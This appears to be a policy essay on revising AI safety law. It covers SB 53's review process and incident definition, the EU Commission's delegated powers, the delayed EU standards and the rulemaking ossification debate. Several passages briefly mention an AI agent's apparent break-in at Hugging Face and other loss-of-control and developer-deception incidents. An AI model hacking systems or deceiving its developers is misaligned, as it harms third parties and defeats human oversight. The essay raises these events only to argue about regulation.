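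Developers can revise their standards the fastest, and they also have the strongest interest in weakening them. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks every year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company may therefore work under the new version for up to 30 days before outsiders see it. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the set of insiders that its security standard had to guard against, and eight days later it applied that standard to a new model for the first time. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. These changes may have been reasonable, but neither company needed outside approval to make them.

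### California's yearly review

The revision procedure that lawmakers adopted in SB 53 is slower than law firms' descriptions suggest. The firms have presented the law's yearly review as a source of flexibility. Orrick calls the law "designed to evolve". BCLP's *From veto to victory* says it builds in flexibility, quoting the March 2025 version of *The California Report*, which said thresholds should be "flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification".

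Under section 22757.14, the California Department of Technology must assess recent developments and recommend whether to update the law's three definitions of who is covered. It must send its recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department can't change the definitions itself, and the section doesn't require the legislature to vote on its recommendations. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's list of reports that agencies owe, lists no end date for this duty. The entry showed no filed report in August 2026, and none had appeared by early December.

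California statutes normally take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass. If lawmakers adopt the department's first recommendations during 2027, the new definitions will apply from 1 January 2028, nineteen months after the department stopped accepting comments. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given capability would fall over that period by a factor of

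6^(19/12) ≈ 17.

The slower rate implied by Patel and Han's experiments gives a factor of about 2.7. A single number that suited the evidence of June 2026 would be slightly or badly out of date on the day it took effect. To allow for this, lawmakers could adopt a schedule of falling numbers or pass an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

The yearly review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so a change to it had to start elsewhere. OpenAI requested amendments ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills, and The Next Web reported doubts that the company could get them through in time. It did not, and the definition stayed as it was. The session formally closed with the governor's signing deadline of 30 September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*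 (2026).

Newsom had meanwhile started a separate review by signing the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. The order directed the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws by 16 November. One item was to extend the incident definition to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. The order came 59 days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach and gave the agency another 59 days. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that the recommendations could be the basis for a special legislative session.

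Governor Newsom of California released the AI safety recommendations, which include wider incident reporting, on 18 November. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, wanted Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers.

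The new legislature met on 7 December. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that lawmakers introduced bills that day proposing a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. Until a bill passes, the old definition applies. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect almost eighteen months after the breach.

Agencies may also need months to implement a law after it passes. In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on independent verifiers and AI auditors, and his order told agencies to speed up the work on them. The order still allows until 1 May 2027 for the criteria that verifiers must meet, and until 1 December 2027 for the preparatory work under the other law.

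### What earlier drafts would have allowed

Earlier California bills gave agencies more power. *SB 1047*, which Newsom vetoed, would have required the Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the definition of a "covered model" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the regulations, according to drafts collected by LegiPlex.

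The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have given a similar power to the state's attorney general, with limits described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). From 2027 the attorney general could have redefined "large developer" by regulation, after weighing much the same factors the Department of Technology must now consider. If the attorney general issued no regulation, the old definition would have stayed in force. The attorney general could not have added developers that were poorly funded or well behind the frontier, but would have had to send the legislature a proposal promptly if such developers turned out to pose a catastrophic risk.

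Lawmakers removed this power in the final weeks. The committee's September analysis lists the change among those made to address opponents' concerns, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The amendments appeared in print so late that some advocates may not have had time to update their positions.

There were decent reasons to hesitate. Under the July draft, only the attorney general could have sued companies, so one elected official would have decided both whom the law covered and whom to sue. SB 1047 avoided that problem with a separate board, but this required creating a new institution. Many people also think elected lawmakers should decide for themselves which companies carry a legal burden.

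Neither bill's yearly rulemaking on coverage would have fixed the incident definition. But the July draft of SB 53 had a wider definition, which covered loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property" and deception of the developer, without requiring proof that the deception increased catastrophic risk. Hugging Face's cleanup costs might well have met the property criterion. If so, California would not have needed a quick revision in 2026, at least for that event.

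Under the final law, California's Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's, but it can't add types of incidents to the state's list.

### What the European Commission can change

The EU AI Act gives the Commission much wider powers. The table shows the position under the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Part of the Act | Can the Commission amend it alone? |
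|---|---|
| The 10^25 compute threshold, and benchmarks that supplement it | Yes |
| Criteria for designating other models as a systemic risk (Annex XIII) | Yes |
| Documentation for general-purpose models (Annexes XI and XII) | Yes |
| Technical documentation for high-risk systems (Annex IV) | Yes |
| List of high-risk uses (Annex III) | Yes, if a new use is as risky as those already listed |
| Definition of a serious incident | No |
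| Reporting deadlines for high-risk systems | No |
| Duty of high-risk systems to log events | No |

The delegation runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects. Either body can revoke it at any time, and either can block a particular act within three months, a period they may extend to six. For a compute threshold, this arrangement is probably better than California's, because the Commission can act within a few months and elected politicians can still stop it.

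The EU has the same gap as California, though. In both places, officials can review or change the coverage rules fairly often, but the definition of an incident can change only through new legislation. Lawmakers seem to have expected faster computers and bigger models but thought less about new ways a system could go wrong.

The Commission can fill part of the gap by issuing guidance on how it interprets the word "serious", which would help a company decide whether to report an agent's break-in. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025, and the Commission published a draft on 26 September. Guidance cannot add an outcome to the Act's list, and a court may interpret the Act differently.

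The Code of Practice is easier to change than the Act because the AI Office can arrange a new version without a vote in Parliament. Even so, experts took more than nine months to write the current version, from the end of September 2024 to 10 July 2025, and finished ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

Europe's harmonised standards have taken much longer. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards that would support the Act's high-risk rules by 30 April 2025, but the two bodies missed the deadline. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. But the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, so companies would have had to comply before the standards were ready.

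On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU technology law. The AI amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. They moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

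EU lawmakers took about eight months to amend a law that had taken them 39 months to write. They can evidently work quickly when a deadline is close and most companies want the same thing. They may not be as quick to add a burden on companies, such as a wider definition of a serious incident.

The episode also shows that revision can penalise companies that prepare early. A hospital supplier that spent money to be ready for August 2026 gained no advantage over a competitor that had waited. If this happens often, companies will learn to wait. The Commission had first proposed that the rules start once standards were available, or on the two later dates at the latest. Fixed dates are easier to plan around, but the same problem will recur if the standards are delayed again. The European version of the logging standard, expected in June 2027, would leave companies about six months to prepare.

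### Does rulemaking have to be slow?

American lawyers have argued for more than thirty years about whether agencies can revise their rules reasonably quickly. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, McGarity (1992) argued that they increasingly could not. The basic procedure only requires a federal agency to publish a proposal, consider the public's comments and explain its final rule. But Congress and successive presidents had added economic analyses and reviews by the White House budget office, and judges had begun to examine agencies' reasoning closely, so agencies had to prepare to defend every paragraph in court.

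McGarity called the result ossification, a term he took from Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency. The agencies he described could have handled new rules but found them too laborious to write, whereas Internet protocols ossify because equipment fails when it meets a new form of the protocol. He thought the work involved in rulemaking also led agencies to leave outdated rules in place and to turn to informal guidance, which they could issue without the same scrutiny.

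Yackee and Yackee tested the claim with data in two studies. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) compared federal rules that had gone through extra procedures with rules that had not. The extra procedures did not generally slow agencies down, and were sometimes associated with faster completion. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) followed the Department of the Interior from 1950 to 1990, when courts and presidents added many of the requirements McGarity complained about. The department kept issuing many rules, mostly at a reasonable speed, and the evidence of ossification was mixed and fairly weak.

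Pierce replied the same year in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*. He objected that few of Interior's rules were economically important, so they were weak evidence about the expensive and disputed rules McGarity had in mind. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had reviewed 16 larger rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen. Data on rules that agencies started also leave out the revisions they never attempted, which were an important part of McGarity's argument.

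The two sides may both be right, but about different rules. Routine and technical rules seem to move quickly, while costly rules that well-funded opponents will challenge in court move slowly. Adding a field to an incident form for a handful of AI developers looks more like a routine change, while bringing hundreds of companies under the law for the first time looks like the kind of rule that opponents would challenge.

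Rules can take years to write even when legislators leave the details to an agency, as cyber incident reporting shows. In March 2022, Congress passed a law that required companies in critical industries to report serious cyberattacks, and left the definitions to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA proposed rules in April 2024, missed its deadline of October 2025 and moved its target to May 2026, more than four years after the law passed. It had estimated that the rules would cover about 316,000 organisations, so many people had reason to object. State laws on frontier AI cover far fewer companies, but those companies can afford very good lawyers to contest the rules.

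### The price of frequent revision

The main argument for frequent revision is that slower revision has already failed. SB 53's incident definition did not cover the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic's disclosure about training compute cast doubt on the law's main threshold before the first yearly review was due. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that lawmakers should begin by requiring transparency, because detailed rules cannot keep up with AI. That is sensible, but a transparency law still has to define what companies must disclose, and that definition also goes out of date.

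Each revision costs companies money because they have to change their software, retrain staff and ask lawyers what the new wording means. The expense is small when the form is short and only a few large developers file it. It is harder on a firm like the medical wholesaler, which may only ever file one report and will not follow yearly amendments. Frequent changes to the rules on coverage are the most disruptive, because they can catch a developer halfway through a training run.

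Revision also damages statistics, even when an agency classifies a sample of reports under both the old and new versions. Suppose each comparability ratio has an independent error of about 10%. An agency that revises its categories every year has to multiply four ratios to compare the fifth year with the first, and the combined error is roughly

√4 × 10% = 20%.

With a single revision over the same period, it would be 10%. The agency could avoid most of this by adding subcategories each year and changing the main headings only occasionally.

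Lobbying is the hardest cost to estimate. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, describes SB 53 as a law that was weaker after the technology industry lobbied. If opponents have a 20% chance of weakening a definition at any one review, five yearly reviews give them a chance of

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

of succeeding at least once. The same arithmetic applies to people who want a stronger definition, so the outcome depends on who can afford to turn up every year. A large developer employs people for this purpose, and a small advocacy group may have to choose between California and Brussels.

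However, when a rule rarely changes, lobbyists concentrate their effort on one occasion. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, recalls that eight of California's members of Congress intervened over SB 1047, although it was a state bill. A concession won in a rush, such as the injury requirement in SB 53, can then last for years. Developers don't always push in the same direction, as OpenAI showed when it requested a stricter law.

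The Carnegie study *Trust but Verify* describes an evidence dilemma in which governments may entrench ineffective policies by acting early or leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting. It warns that California's first decisions will shape its handling of AI risk for years. These decisions include which companies to cover, how much detail to demand in safety frameworks and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

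The dilemma is worse when the early rule is hard to change. A government that can correct a definition in three months risks little by adopting an imperfect one now. If correction takes eighteen months and a new coalition in the legislature, waiting for better evidence is more attractive. The Carnegie study expresses hope that SB 53 will itself produce the evidence for later policy. The public safety frameworks can serve that purpose, but incident reports are a poor source because events outside the definition are not counted. The state's first summary of incident reports is due on 1 January 2027, and a low number could mean either that little went wrong or that the definition was too narrow.

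### Reviews, expiry dates and narrow powers

A scheduled review ensures that somebody looks at the rule, but the reviewer may have the wrong subject or no power to act. California's review of three definitions has both problems. Lawmakers could add the incident definition to the list with one sentence. They could also require a vote on the department's recommendations within a fixed number of days, so that they would have to reject good advice openly instead of ignoring it. SB 53's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), state that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time", but they set no date for deciding whether that time has come.

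A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. This forces a decision, but if lawmakers fail to act, even for unrelated reasons, the rule disappears. A 2015 federal law protected American companies from some lawsuits when they shared information about cyberattacks. It expired on 30 September 2025, during a budget dispute that had little to do with it, and Congress revived it only in November, at first until the end of January. A similar lapse in an AI reporting law would leave a gap in the data and could remove legal protection from a company that had just reported something.

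Lawmakers can reverse the default by putting the expiry date on an exception instead of on the rule. For example, they could let SB 53's requirement of death or bodily injury lapse after two years unless they renewed it. Loss of control would then become reportable even without death or injury, and companies that wanted the narrower wording would have to argue for it again with two years of evidence.

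Reviews prompted by incidents happen when people are paying attention. On 7 May 2021, a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the US East Coast. Twenty days later, the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline companies to report cyber incidents within 12 hours. The order applied for one year, and when the agency renewed it in 2022, it extended the deadline to 24 hours. The first version was probably too strict, but the expiry date gave the agency an early chance to correct it.

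A review that follows an incident tends to produce a rule fitted to that incident, as OpenAI's proposed wording closely fitted its own breach. A deadline for a second, wider review would reduce this risk. So would a duty to review the rule after a near miss, when it could still be revised before people are harmed.

The remaining option is to delegate limited power to an agency. SB 53 could have let the Office of Emergency Services add types of reportable incident by regulation, but not change penalties or bring new companies under the law. Under California's procedure for emergency regulations, an agency gives five working days' notice, and a state legal office then has ten days to review the text. The regulation normally lasts 180 days, with limited extensions, while the agency goes through the full rulemaking process. With this power, the office could have required reports of similar events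 before the end of August 2026 if it had started work when OpenAI announced its role in the breach.

An agency's power to add incident types would need limits to keep companies and lawmakers from fighting it. The legislature could copy the EU and give itself three months to reject a new type. Except in emergencies, new types could take effect only on two fixed dates a year, so that companies would not face constant changes. The agency should also have to publish any comments it received from companies, so that outsiders could see who had asked for which wording. It would still need staff who could recognise a new kind of incident and, in California's case, a law requiring someone to report it to them.
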